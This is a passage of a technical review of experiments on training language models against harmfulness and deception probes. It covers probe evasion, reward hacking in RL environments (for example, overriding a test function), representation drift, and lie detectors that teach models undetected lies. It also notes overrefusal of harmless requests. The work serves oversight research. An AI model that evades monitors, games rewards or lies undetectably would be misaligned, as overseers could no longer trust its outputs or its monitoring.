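It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects greater honesty. The flat-Earth user asked for a persuasive text, which can be written without trying to deceive anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised the same problem about roleplay labels. Training on instructed lies may have taught the model to refuse instructions to argue for false claims, which would raise its MASK score even if it remained just as likely to lie without being instructed to.

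### How well the safety holds up

None of the attacks in the experiment targeted the probe training, and Libon and colleagues note that attacks designed to beat this kind of defence have succeeded before. They call their robustness results a proof of concept.

One of the attacks, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), was also weak. It searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. Abliterated Llama, which already complies, scored 0.76 on a plain request and 0.34 with the GCG string, probably because the string made its answers worse. A low score under GCG is therefore weak evidence of safety here. The prefill results are more convincing, with the ordinary, safety-trained Llama scoring 0.59 and the model trained against an updated linear probe scoring 0.14.

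The researchers also applied abliteration to the trained models. It raised ordinary Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The scores of three of the four models trained against retrained probes rose more, by 0.18 to 0.22. The abliteration software searches for the change that leaves the fewest refusals, but these models hardly ever refuse explicitly, so it had few refusals to remove. A procedure aimed at harmful content itself might work better.

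Libon and colleagues further trained four probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four became harmful again. The StrongREJECT score of the model trained against a retrained linear probe rose from 0.08 to 0.91, while that of the ordinary safety-trained Llama rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that the small adapter is easy to overwrite, but they have not tested this. A developer using probe training would have to apply it last or repeat it after any further training.

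### What a fresh probe can show

The main worry is that training against a probe will hide the unwanted property from later monitoring. Libon and colleagues tested this by fitting fresh linear probes to the trained models. On models trained against updated probes, the fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88–0.89 and 0.99 on the original models.

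This is good evidence that training neither erased the difference between harmful and harmless texts nor recoded it non-linearly. The result held at most layers throughout training. The workshop version reported that it held at every layer, but the later paper found that some of the last layers became harder to read in models trained against retrained probes.

Training preserved the probe's signal, but that signal was not very strong on this dataset to begin with, so an AUROC close to the original does not make the probe a good monitor. If the scores of each class followed Gaussian curves of equal width, the original AUROC of 0.88 would mean catching about 25% of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate, and the AUROC of 0.87 after training would mean catching about 23%.

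The main test of the fresh probes used BeaverTails answers, and a second test used the original model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts. The trained model wrote neither set, so these tests show only that it still represents other writers' harmful text differently from their harmless text. A monitor in use has to catch the harmful answers that the trained model itself still produces. Those answers remained after training against a probe, so they may be unusually hard for a probe to recognise.

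A probe can also get a high AUROC by recognising words. In the informal write-up *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at many points during the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. AUROC was about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have understood the prompts. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to roughly 0.6–0.8.

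Libon and colleagues took both classes from BeaverTails in their main test, which makes this shortcut harder to use. But one of their additional tests compares harmful requests with harmless Alpaca ones, much as Maruyama and Pace did, so its AUROC of 0.93–0.99 is less impressive. The bomb recipe may be another example. A fresh probe gave the answer as a whole a low score but gave its highest scores to the token "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but we would equally expect this result from a probe that responds to the word.

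For dishonesty, the 0.98–0.99 figure comes from the same kind of instructed lies that the probes learned from. On MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, fresh probes reached only 0.72 after the model was trained against a linear probe. The score for the original model was 0.73, so training did not cause the low score. Both before and after training, the linear probe could not reliably recognise the lies that matter most for judging the method.

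Lies that a model has learned to tell may be even harder to detect. *Did you lie* describes tests on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie, and whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, where lie detectors had improved as the models became more capable. A fresh probe that works on instructed lies could therefore miss deception that a model learned in training.

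All of these results also come from runs of 30 to 50 steps. Libon and colleagues leave open what stronger optimisation would do, and a longer run might lower the loss in ways that these runs were too short to find.

### Training a model to lie detectably

Training on a probe's gradient can also make a model's lies easier to detect. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment of this kind. The "most forbidden technique" is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's name for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it.

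The experimenter fitted a deception probe to Llama 3.1 8B with Apollo Research's code, using the roleplaying scenarios. The probe worked well on new roleplaying examples and on the instructed pairs, and reasonably well on AI Liar, a set of paired prompts with and without an incentive to lie, but it failed on the insider-trading scenarios. The experimenter then froze the probe and fine-tuned the model on the same roleplaying examples, with a loss that rewarded correct classification by the probe. A KL term kept the outputs close to the original model's. In earlier runs without it, the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

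After training, the probe was better on held-out roleplaying examples but worse at recognising deception elicited in other ways. Reducing the adapter's rank from 64 to 32 kept the gain on roleplaying and recovered some of the lost transfer, but transfer did not quite return to its original level.

This could happen because the gradient pushes lies along +w and honest answers along −w, so the adapter needs a feature that distinguishes them. Any feature that marks the lies in the roleplaying stories will work, even one that has little to do with deception. On another dataset, that feature may be missing or may appear in honest answers. The experimenter thought training might have picked out a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets, but gave five-to-one odds that the feature was spurious. The experiment used only one model, so neither explanation is well established.

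Training for detectability can carry over to new data. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, which are factual errors but not necessarily lies. They trained some probes on an unchanged model and others together with a LoRA adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 on the type of text used in training. AUROC rose about as much on two types of text that were not in the training data, from 0.856 to 0.896 on medical questions and from 0.845 to 0.885 on mathematics problems.

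The gain on mathematics was less clear for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.875, but the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false positive rate fell from 69% to 65%.

Obeso and colleagues noticed that joint training with little regularisation also made some models more likely to admit uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. A stronger KL penalty kept the 8B model's outputs almost unchanged and still gave an AUROC of 0.890, so most of the improvement in detection did not depend on changing the model's behaviour.

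The two experiments differ in what the probe detected and in whether it could adapt, so comparing them cannot show why only one gain transferred. The difference in training data is a plausible explanation. The lie experiment used a single, fairly small set of roleplaying scenarios, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers from five models on a wide range of subjects. With that much variety, a feature specific to one kind of prompt would have reduced the loss very little.

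## Does a probe used only as a reward also get evaded?

Reinforcement learning can use a probe without sending any gradient through it. The training software runs the probe on a finished response and subtracts the score from the response's reward. A model can still evade the probe by writing text that the probe misjudges. Researchers disagree about whether the model also learns to represent the same text differently, and experimental results so far conflict.

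### Two ways to lower a penalty

Let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes a text τ, and s(τ) the probe's score when the model processes that text. Both depend on the model's weights. The expected score over all possible texts is

J = Σ π(τ) s(τ)

Differentiating with respect to the weights gives two sums, Σ s(τ)∇π(τ) and Σ π(τ)∇s(τ), by the product rule. Since ∇π = π∇log π, both are averages over texts that the model samples:

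∇J = E[s(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)]

The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score a given text receives. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version with a separate penalty at each token.

Suppose a model lies with probability 0.4, and the probe scores the lie 3 and the honest answer −1. The expected score is 0.4·3 + 0.6·(−1) = 0.6. If the model lies with probability 0.3 instead, the expected score falls to 0.2. It also falls to 0.2 if both scores drop by 0.4, but the model then still lies with probability 0.4.

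Reinforcement learning with a detached probe uses only the first term, because the software treats s(τ) as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient experiments on harmfulness and honesty used only the second term. Reinforcement learning with an attached probe uses both.

The first term cannot directly reward the residual stream rotation described earlier, because that rotation changes the probe's scores but not the probability of any text, so ∇log π has no component along it. A single update also cannot compare two ways of representing the same text, since each text has only one score at that point in training. This is the main argument of those who expect a detached probe to put pressure on behaviour and leave the activations mostly unchanged.

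Others reply that reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things that have no usable gradient. If some combination of behaviour and internal state earns a high reward without triggering the probe, enough sampling will find it and training will reinforce it. On this view, detaching the probe only slows evasion down, and experiments that found no evasion were too short. Even if a probe missed only one lie in 10,000, a large training run would eventually produce a lie that it missed.

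In that last example, though, the probe misjudges a text, and both sides can agree that a reward favours such texts. They disagree about whether the score of a fixed text also falls. It could, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. If low-scoring responses come from an internal state further along −w, making those responses more likely may strengthen that state, which would lower the scores of other responses too. The first term neither selects for this side effect nor prevents it.

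### Three environments with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for both effects in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments where it learns to exploit a flaw in the reward (reward hacking).

In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems and is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version overrides the real one, and a wrong solution can earn full reward. In the medical environment, the model gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. The biography environment gives double weight to the number of facts in a short biography, and the model learns to invent facts. Without a monitor,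 its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while the share of correct facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

The coding and medical runs each lasted 400 GRPO steps with 256 responses per step, or about 100,000 responses per run, compared with at most 800 in the gradient experiments on harmfulness. The biography runs lasted 200 steps. Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

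Wong and colleagues' main probe is nonlinear. A small neural network with 100 hidden units processes the activation at each token, and an attention step combines the results into one score between 0 and 1. They chose this design after logistic regressions on the mean activation or on the last token failed. Those simpler probes were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. They give no figures for this. If this pattern holds generally, their main results may understate how easily a model can evade a simple linear probe on long responses.

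The coding environment used a "naive" probe trained on examples of lying, sycophancy and sandbagging, but none of the loophole itself. The probe read layer 22 of 36 in the model being trained, not in a frozen copy. Its threshold was set for 5% false positives on its own validation data, and each flagged response lost 3 points, the same amount a correct solution earned. On coding responses, this threshold caught 51% of the hacks and flagged 9.6% of the other responses.

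The penalty gave little protection. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original.

### Evasion through text, then through activations

Wong and colleagues also ran the original model on the trained model's text to find out how the hacks evaded the probe. If a hack also gets a low score on the original model's activations, the text itself evades the probe, which is semantic evasion. They measured representation evasion as drift, the score on the trained model's activations minus the score on the original model's.

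For example, a hack might score 0.70 on the original model's activations and 0.46 on the trained model's, a drift of −0.24. The probe's threshold was 0.48, so this hack escapes only because its representation changed. A hack that scores 0.40 on the original model's activations would have escaped without any drift.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once hacking had already become the dominant behaviour. This order is expected, because the probe misses about half of the hacks from the beginning, while the trained model starts out identical to the original and so has no drift. The average drift with the naive probe was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12).

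The drift was mostly near the penalised probe. Scores also fell on a second probe at layer 18, but they did not fall at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. Probes at other layers might therefore detect something that the penalised probe no longer does.

This drift seems to depend on the penalty, not just on ordinary training. Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the update instead of penalising them. Models trained this way still learned to hack through semantic evasion, but their representations of the text did not drift. So neither long training nor learning to hack is enough to produce the drift.

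Across the different ways of applying the probe, a larger penalty relative to the rest of the reward was weakly correlated with more drift toward evasion (r = −0.24, where negative drift means evasion). A larger penalty also suppressed hacking more, with a correlation of −0.65 across probes and language-model judges. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only prints "Hello, world!". Drift averaged −0.62 in the probe-monitored runs that collapsed.

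Wong and colleagues also cite stress tests that reward evasion expressly, in which models did shift their representations around a probe.

### Drift without any hacking

A model can also drift when it isn't reward hacking. In one run, Wong and colleagues used a lower threshold, and the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start. No reward hacking occurred during the run, so all of these flags were false alarms. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing, and the average drift had reached −0.2.

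Training in this run made the probe worse at detecting hacks, although the run looks like a success from the model's outputs. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks from other runs, it caught 89% of them using the original model's activations but only 48% using the trained model's. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks. The penalty had trained the model to avoid false alarms, and the resulting change in its activations also hid real hacks from the probe.

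The in-domain probe gave a more puzzling result. Wong and colleagues trained it on responses from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned the loophole. It was much more accurate than the naive probe, with an AUROC of 0.983 and a recall of 92%. They then repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty and also trained on seven new seeds.

The better probe largely suppressed hacking on both sets of seeds, and hacking never broke out on the three repeated ones. Even so, the probe's drift averaged −0.32 on the new seeds (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27), compared with 0.0 on the repeated seeds (−0.01 to 0.01).

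Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must target a run's representations very specifically to rule out evasion. They may be right, but three repeated runs are few, and a change in data order is a small difference to explain such a large effect. It would help to know whether the new runs produced more false alarms. Few developers could afford to train a large model once without a monitor just to build a probe for an exact repeat.

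### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real probes and judges of similar or higher accuracy.

Their reward figures help explain this. A hack earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and any attempt the monitor flags loses 3 points. If the monitor catches a fraction r of hacks, the average reward for a hack is 3.5 − 3r. Around the time hacking breaks out, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. If the monitor flags a fraction f of honest attempts, their average reward is 0.35·3 + 0.5 − 3f, or 1.55 − 3f. Hacking therefore has the higher average reward unless r − f is at least 0.65.

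For a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors, r − f is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and honest attempts score higher than hacking, 1.25 points against 0.8. At 70% accuracy, r − f is 0.4 and hacking scores higher. The naive probe's measured rates give 0.51 − 0.096 = 0.41, about the same as the 70% monitor. By this arithmetic, the probe's penalty was too weak to stop hacking even before the model learned to evade it. Comparing the probe with the simulated 90% monitor would therefore mix up the effect of low recall with the effect of evasion.

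A simulated random monitor catches every kind of hack at the same rate, so the model gains nothing by rewording a hack. A real probe that catches 51% of hacks on average may catch 90% of one kind and 10% of another. Training shifts the model towards the kind the probe usually misses, which earns an average reward of 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 points. The probe's recall then falls even if the activations for any given text stay the same.

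The experiments with language-model judges isolate semantic evasion, because a judge reads only the text. Hacks that the main judge missed were more likely to include explanations or printed lines such as "All tests passed!", and these additions became more common during training. On three runs, the main judge's accuracy dropped by 43% and that of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30–34%, so text that fools one monitor can also fool others.

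Wong and colleagues then used these findings to design better monitors for the other environments. With a lower threshold, easier problems and screening, the probe cut sycophancy in the medical environment by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The naive probe had not reduced it. In the biography environment, the improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points, because it caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during training. Easier problems reduce hacking even without a monitor, with 60% of runs learning to hack on the easiest coding set, compared with 100% on the hardest.

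Even when Wong and colleagues screened responses with the true labels, hacking still emerged in four of ten coding runs. Some responses overwrote the tests but also solved the problem correctly, and others tried to overwrite the tests and failed. Neither kind counted as a hack, so both stayed in the training data.

### When the original probe survives

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, got better results from detached probes. In one experiment, they used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They gave Qwen3.5-9B an interval containing the target and told it not to open a file that gives the answer. The target is always the lowest number in the interval, so the model can solve every problem without opening the file once it has learned this pattern.

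Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a probe penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file, and its honest success rate reached 96–98%. The penalty worked whether the probe was attached, detached, or applied to the activations of a separate model that never changed.

To test the original probe, Fel and colleagues ran fixed responses from the original model through the trained models. Every model read the same text, so semantic evasion cannot affect the result. When training passed gradients through the probe, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, not far above chance. Without those gradients, it was 0.87–0.90. Newly trained linear probes reached 0.97–0.98 in all cases.

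This supports their conclusion that a probe stays largely reliable when no gradient passes through its score, although its balanced error rate rose from 2% to 10–13%. Models scored through a separate network ended up in the same range, even though their own activations could not affect the reward, so the reward probably did not cause the increase.

The harmfulness experiments isolate the second gradient term more directly. Fel and colleagues used the same data and two models as in the gradient experiments, Mistral 7B and abliterated Llama 3 8B. They rewarded each token based on the harmfulness scores of the text from that token on, and updated the model with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that uses only the first gradient term.

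Within 50 updates, training through the probe lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64. When the same probe served as a detached reward, its AUROC was still 0.84–0.86. A further test added a direct penalty on the trained model's own activations to a method that had used only a frozen copy of the original model. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the direct gradient causes much of the drop in AUROC, although each condition has only one run.

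The harmfulness results show that the probe still ranked harmful answers above safe ones about as well as before. Its old threshold may no longer have worked, though, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged.

The reward also reduced harmful answers more than the probe loss did. A reward from the difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy lowered the StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench from about 0.70 to 0.01, while the probe loss lowered it to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. But the trained models refused more harmless requests. On safe prompts that Fel and colleagues had not used to choose checkpoints, Mistral answered 67%, down from 91%, and Llama 81%, down from 89%. The first gradient term favours any text with a low harmfulness score, and refusing is an easy way to get one.

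### Scoring with a frozen copy

Some of these experiments run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model under training writes a text, the copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. For a fixed text τ, the score is then

s₀(τ) = w·h₀(τ) + b

where h₀ is the copy's activation. Training does not change the copy, so ∇s₀(τ) = 0 and the second gradient term is exactly zero. This is a stronger guarantee than detaching the probe. With a detached probe on the current model, the score of a text can still change from one update to the next, and lower scores then affect later rewards. With a frozen copy, the model can rotate or shift its own activations as much as it likes without changing the score of any text.

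Even when a probe reads a frozen copy of the model, training can still change the text it scores. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside safety in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained a model to write mathematics and programming tasks that another model could solve some of the time. A probe on a frozen copy predicted each task's difficulty, so the other model didn't have to attempt it. Tests with a small solver showed that the share of programming tasks at the right difficulty had risen from 10.1% to 20.0%. But with a single fixed probe, the generated tasks narrowed to one topic. The model had learned to produce a kind of text that the probe rated highly, which freezing the copy could not prevent.

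Fel and colleagues saw something similar for harmfulness. In longer runs against the frozen copy, the models wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were of little use. But the original probe still worked almost as well on Llama as it did without a harmfulness penalty, although on Mistral it lost more accuracy in the final layers.

Running the probe on a frozen copy also changes what the probe can detect. The copy receives only the text, so it can represent only what the original model would infer from that text. If the trained model has learned a new fact and lies about it, the copy's activations may contain no sign that the statement is false. In this respect the probe works like a low-compute text classifier and loses some of the advantage of reading the activations of the model that wrote the text.

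*Features as Rewards* (2026) probably makes the most successful use of a frozen copy. Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own hallucinations. One set of probes finds claims that are likely false, and the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Other probes read a frozen copy of the model and score the retractions and corrections. These are attention probes too. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic.

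The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Most of that reduction came from finding and correcting claims while the model wrote. Without these corrections, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not improved just by making fewer claims. Gemini also preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. These checks make large-scale semantic evasion unlikely, although Gemini had supplied the labels for the probes, and the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes.

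Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rate hardly changed, so the probes still ranked the corrections well after 360 training steps. This suggests that the frozen copy may not be needed after training. But the training never rewarded changes in the model's own activations, so the result is weak evidence of what a penalty on those activations would do. The test also used a single seed, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might lead to evasion.

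### What could explain the different results

The table compares what happened to the original probes when no gradient passed through them.

| Experiment | Model that the probe read | Updates | Effect on the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, coding, naive probe | The model under training | 400 | Average drift of −0.24 |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | The model under training | 150 | Balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 |
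| Same, separate reader | An unchanging larger model | 150 | Same range |
| Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | The model under training | 50 | AUROC of 0.84–0.86, compared with 0.87 without a penalty |
| Prasad and colleagues, hallucination | A frozen copy | 360 | Choice of corrections about as good as before |

Freezing the copy explains why Prasad and colleagues saw no representation evasion, but it does not explain the conflict between the other two papers, because Fel and colleagues also penalised the current model's own activations in some runs. The original probe still worked nearly as well in those runs as in the others.

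Training length may matter for harmfulness, where the comparison between a detached and an attached probe covers only 50 updates. It is a weaker explanation for Countdown, because representation evasion in the coding environment appeared within the first 200 steps, which is not much longer than Countdown's 150 updates.

The papers also measure different things. Drift is the average change in a probe's score on the trained model's own responses. If all scores fall by 0.24, drift is large and AUROC stays the same. This could reconcile the coding results with those on harmfulness. It doesn't easily reconcile them with the Countdown results, which use balanced accuracy, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold.

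A more promising explanation is how long the penalty stays active. In Countdown, the model soon learned an honest method that worked almost every time. Fel and colleagues scaled the penalty by how much the task rewards varied within each group of responses, so it disappeared when all the responses to a problem earned the same reward. Little of the penalty therefore remained once the model could solve the problems honestly.

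The coding problems were much harder. Hacking kept increasing the reward, and the naive probe kept flagging some hacks, so responses with lower probe scores kept getting more reward. The run without hacking fits the same pattern, because the probe's many false alarms kept the penalty active. The absence of drift under screening also fits, because screening never adds reward for a low score. The in-domain probe on new seeds fits less well, because it was accurate and hacking stayed rare, yet drift was larger than with the naive probe.

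Differences between the probes could also matter. Fel and colleagues used linear probes, while Wong and colleagues' drift figures come from an attention probe with a non-linear network. We can't infer which type is more vulnerable to representation evasion from the early failures of linear probes on longer responses, because a longer response is a change in the text.

Repeating the coding runs with a detached linear probe, once on the current model and once on a frozen copy, could separate most of these explanations. Both versions would need measurements of drift, recall at the original threshold and AUROC on the same fixed texts.

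## What do models learn when a lie detector labels their training data?

A probe can influence a model's training even if it never scores what the model writes during that training. Developers run the probe on a set of finished answers, use the results to help decide which of two answers is better, and train the model on those preferences. The model gets no gradient through the probe and, unlike in the coding experiments, no reward computed from the probe's score. But the probe's mistakes end up in the labels, so if it misses a certain kind of lie, training can reward that kind of lie.

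People who can check every answer carefully are expensive, while cheaper labellers are easier to fool and may prefer a reassuring falsehood to an awkward truth. Developers could save money by using a lie detector to pick out the answers that need the expensive check. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They found that it can make a model honest or teach it to tell lies that the detector misses. The result depends mainly on how many lies the detector catches and how the model is trained.

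### From detector to label

Cundy and Gleave had language models write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question that relates to a sensitive one, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

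The detector is a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applied at the end of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. When they varied its threshold, catching over 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers. In SOLiD, a false alarm costs money because an expensive labeller has to look at the answer, but it doesn't lower the answer's reward.

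Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it catches. A missed lie earns more than the truth because the cheap labeller is assumed to like it better. The rewards then set the odds in each comparison:

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

A missed lie beats the truthful answer 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for caught lies, which doesn't match its own formula.)

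DPO trains directly on these labelled pairs. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave first used the pairs to train a reward model, a copy of Llama that learns to predict which answers the labellers prefer.

### When a lie pays

Suppose the detector catches a fraction t of lies. If a missed lie earns u, a caught lie c and an honest answer h, the average lie earns (1 − t)·u + t·c. Honesty pays better once

t > (u − h)/(u − c)

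Suppose, for illustration, that a missed lie gets a reward of 3, an honest answer 1 and a caught lie −1. Honesty has the higher average reward once the detector catches more than a fraction t = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 of lies. If it catches 60%, the average reward for lying is 0.4·3 − 0.6·1 = 0.6, less than the 1 for honesty.

As with the reward hacks in the coding environment, that average can hide large differences between kinds of lies. If the detector catches 90% of outright denials but only 30% of equally common lies of omission, the average reward for an omission is 0.7·3 − 0.3 = 1.8, and a model that lies only by omission gets more reward than an honest one.

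With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, where t is the fraction of lies the detector catches. This equals the reward for honesty when t = 1/3. If the model couldn't learn which lies the detector misses, honesty should have earned more than lying whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies.

### Why exploration matters

It was not enough under GRPO. The table shows three of the trained models. Its third column follows from the labelling odds above, and its last column comes from a judge model's verdicts on the trained models' answers.

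| Training | Lies caught during labelling | Comparisons won by the lie | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The original Llama lied in 22% of its answers. In the second row, lies lost most of their comparisons, yet the model ended up lying almost all the time. Under GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

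Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Under GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A lie of a kind the detector tends to miss can score higher than an honest answer to the same prompt, which makes the model more likely to write similar lies. DPO uses only the two answers already in the dataset. No prompt has both a caught lie and a missed lie, so the model has little chance to learn what separates them. It mostly learns how often the lie is the preferred answer, and its deception rates are much closer to that average.

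GRPO can exploit the detector's mistakes only if the reward model has learned them. With 58,500 preference pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies leaves about 2,900 missed lies to learn from, while one that catches 70% leaves about 17,500. When Cundy and Gleave trained a more powerful reward model on the assigned rewards instead of the noisy comparisons, GRPO produced deceptive models even at somewhat higher detection rates. A more accurate reward model can therefore make the outcome worse, because it reproduces the detector's mistakes more closely.

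This is probably not the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, deception rose from about 25% to 90%, but the share of missed lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%.

The KL penalty also made a large difference. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty (a coefficient below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it had no significant effect. The penalty can help here because the model evades the detector by writing different text, which the penalty restrains. It cannot stop a model from rotating its activations. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it helps only if the reference model is fairly honest.

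### Which lies get through

Cundy and Gleave scored the trained models' answers using the original model's activations, so the evasion they report comes from the content of the answers. In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) refitted the detector on the activations of trained 8B and 70B models to check whether a fresh probe would do better. The rate of undetected lies changed by no more than the variation between runs. The fresh probe learned from the same dataset as the original, so it may well miss the same kinds of lies.

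Some of these blind spots come from surface cues. Cundy and Gleave varied the answer to one DolusChat question by hand. The detector still recognised the lie in casual language, in Russian and as a poem, which suggests that it responds to meaning. But they could also get it to score a false answer as probably truthful just by choosing the wording. Although this is a single example, it shows that the detector relies partly on phrasing.

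The evasion was also incomplete. The GRPO model that lied 93% of the time kept nearly all its answers below the threshold used in labelling, but many of them still scored well above truthful answers, because the labels gave it no reward for lowering its scores further. A lower threshold could catch many of those lies but would also cause more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, but it is hard to verify that a detector meets this condition. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own DolusChat answers, usually with an instruction to deceive, and separately examined the lies the models told without that instruction. The detector ranked instructed lies above truthful answers to the same prompt 90–100% of the time, but it did so for spontaneous lies only 53–72% of the time. At the threshold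 in use, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Some of the labels may be wrong. But a detector that catches 95% of instructed lies could still catch too few spontaneous ones for training to reward honesty over lying. The weak results in *Did you lie* on models that researchers had trained to lie support this possibility.

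### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The follow-up extended SOLiD to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using an on-policy method similar to GRPO. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This is encouraging because a larger reward model could have learned the detector's mistakes more precisely. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models did favour missed lies more strongly, but this seems to have been offset by the larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began.

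Part of the trend may have little to do with the detector, though. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. The judge counts a claim as deceptive if the context doesn't support it, and small models often invent such claims. The 405B results also come from few runs, and *Did you lie* leaves open whether lie detectors still improve with model size when the lies are learned in training.

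The measured rate of deception also depends on the judge prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a stricter prompt than Cundy and Gleave. On 200 answers from an 8B model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, 57.5% counted as deceptive under Cundy and Gleave's prompt and 74% under the stricter one. A human annotator agreed with the stricter prompt in 28 of the 33 disputed cases, many of which involved omitting or playing down a problem. Cundy and Gleave's deception rates may therefore be too low.

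Detectors trained on other data flagged more honest answers. At a 90% detection rate, the DolusChat detector flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama models and 1.9% for Qwen models. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. The trained models were about as honest as before, but sending about half of Qwen's honest answers to expensive labellers defeats the purpose of the method.

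The SOLiD-Defer variant skips the expensive labellers and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. If the detector flags a fraction f of honest answers, the average reward for honest answers is 1 − 2f. In one test, the detector caught 99% of lies but also flagged about half of the honest answers. The average reward was then about 0 for honest answers and −0.97 for lies, so the incentive still favoured honesty. The variant produced about as few undetected lies as ordinary SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave had seen more lying in one run at a 95% detection rate, but the follow-up did not reproduce this.

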